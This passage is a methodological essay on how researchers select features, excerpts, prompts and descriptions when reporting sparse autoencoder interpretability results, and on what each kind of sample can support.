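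Sharma then picked eight features by eye for the main experiments, because they were visually interpretable and covered a range of aircraft parts. In these experiments, Sharma blurred the relevant image patches or switched the features off, using only each feature's top 50 patches. The results therefore apply to strong activations of hand-picked features. Sharma acknowledges this and the features' flaws. One, for example, responds mainly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737, but also to the area around its engines.

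Ranking features by the damage their removal does can be misleading, because features aligned with the direction in which activations vary most can inflate the measured effect. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, excluding such features from the ranking reduced the average effect of GPT-2's top 50 features from 0.0966 to 0.0130. Ranking by interpretability score is no more reliable, since the top ten can change almost completely when different excerpts are sampled.

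### Which excerpts get printed

Suppose 8 of a feature's top 20 excerpts fit its description. An author who prints only 5 of those 8 makes the description look perfect. If the author drew 5 of the 20 at random, all 5 would fit only about 0.4% of the time.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* shows "representative examples" from each feature's top 20. Someone has to judge which examples are representative, and a person who already has a description in mind may well favour the ones that match it. The link to a random sample of the feature's activations is a good safeguard against picked excerpts, but not against picked features, because the authors still chose the feature. In the browser that Bricken and colleagues published, readers can guard against picked features by sorting the features randomly and judging for themselves.

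Printing a feature's top five excerpts in order would stop the author from choosing which ones to show, but it would still make the feature look easier to interpret than it is. In the intruder test from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, people did better on the most strongly activating excerpts than on average.

For each feature, *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives the model that writes the descriptions five top contexts and five chosen at random from those where the feature fires. The prompt includes the random ones as "a less-biased view of where it fires". Authors could print the same mixture for human readers in only a few more lines per feature.

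Researchers also choose which prompts to demonstrate features on. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for example, attribution found eight of the ten most influential features on a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The paper calls this "a somewhat cherry-picked example". With a different comparison token, the method sometimes found features broadly related to trivia questions or places. On some other prompts, it found mostly features of the input or output, with no interesting intermediate steps. The eight-out-of-ten result is accurate for that prompt, but it doesn't show how well attribution works on prompts in general.

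### Which description gets kept

Several descriptions often fit the same excerpts, and researchers may simply publish the neatest one. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives an example of misleading stored excerpts. Neuronpedia had 45 activating examples for one feature, most of them containing the English word "the". The researchers tried every token in the model's vocabulary in short contexts and found 22 that activated the feature, none of which appeared in the 45 examples. "InThe" reached an activation of 40.25, "inthe" 29, and the Italian words "Nei", "Nella" and "Nel" between 15 and 22. Related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew also activated it.

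There are at least three candidate descriptions: "the", "in the" in many languages, and Italian words for "in the". The multilingual description seems better than the Italian one, because the two strongest tokens in that list are English. Yet the Italian description is the most specific, and it scored a perfect 1.0 both for covering activating text and for rejecting borderline cases. Readers would miss this problem if a paper printed only the winning description and its scores. Printing the runner-up as well would take one more line.

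Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their descriptions across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so an author who wanted a good coffee feature would have many to choose from. Three of these features share the description "references to coffee" but behave differently, and one of the three fires on the fragment "coff" rather than on coffee.

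They also tested whether more detailed descriptions distinguish features. They took five coffee-related features from one layer, with descriptions such as "references to cafés and coffee culture", and wrote a list of ten terms to match each description. If the descriptions were right, each feature should have responded to its own list more strongly than the other four did. This happened for only two of the five lists.

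The test was unfair to at least one feature. Its description mentions drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", but the feature fires mainly after "cup of" or "drank", even when the next word is "poison". It doesn't fire on "coffee" alone, so it was unlikely to fire on a list of isolated terms like "Pinot Noir". This also shows that the description is poor, and "what comes after 'cup of'" would be more accurate, though less appealing.

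### The case for chosen examples

Ronge and colleagues object that published SAE results tend to showcase the most interpretable features, so readers can't tell what share of features is unclear. The objection is fair, but their own evidence has the same limit. They looked for features that misbehave and found them easily, which proves that such features exist but doesn't show how common they are.

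One good example is enough to prove that something exists, which is a legitimate aim. Bricken and colleagues call the features in their detailed case studies "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze" and offer them as an existence proof. Software can recognise Arabic script or DNA, so they could test features for these much more thoroughly than a random feature about, say, fantasy games. They examine how interpretable the typical feature is in a separate section, using a separate sample.

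*Scaling Monosemanticity* also separates its chosen examples from its evidence about features in general. It says that its four specificity cases were picked for being straightforward and aren't meant to be representative. For evidence about features in general, it compares 100 random features with 100 random neurons. That comparison supports the claim that features are more interpretable than neurons on average, which is weaker than the claim that most features are interpretable.

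Hand-picked examples also make a method easier to understand. A reader who has seen the Golden Gate Bridge feature knows what researchers mean by a feature, which is hard to convey with an average score. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) accepts such illustrations but calls cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" when researchers use it to evaluate methods. One risk it identifies is that the field will come to favour methods that work well on simple cases and fail on complex ones.

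In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much picking interpretable features inflates results. Ten participants saw images that strongly activate one feature map in an image network and had to say which of two new images also would. With photographs as the examples, they were right 92% of the time overall. They did slightly better on feature maps picked for being interpretable than on random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.59). The difference was also not significant with computer-generated examples (p = 0.18).

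This is only mildly reassuring because the test could hardly have found a large difference. The new images came from the extremes of the activation range, which made the task easy, and accuracy of 92% left little room for the better feature maps to score higher. Picked units might still do better on images with moderate activations.

### What each sample can support

Readers can go wrong when they use a sample to answer a question it wasn't drawn for. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* takes 22 safety-related features that *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists for its smallest SAE, finds counterparts for only seven among those listed for the largest, and treats this as evidence that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features. But the Anthropic researchers had found features of interest mainly by writing prompts about a topic and seeing which features fired, so the lists were never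 complete. A commenter gave 80% odds that the largest SAE had counterparts for at least some of the missing 15. The lists alone can't show whether a feature is missing from the SAE or only from the paper.

| How researchers chose the features | Claim the sample can support |
|---|---|
| Picked for clarity | Features like these exist |
| Found with prompts about a topic | At least one feature responds to the topic |
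| Ranked by activation | What the strongest or most common features are like |
| Random among live features | What share of the features that fire are clear |
| Random among all features | What share of the whole SAE is clear |
| Matched to a list of concepts fixed in advance | How much of a subject the features cover |

Checking for a feature for each concept in a known set can help show whether features are missing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* did this with London's boroughs. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60%, even in the largest SAE.
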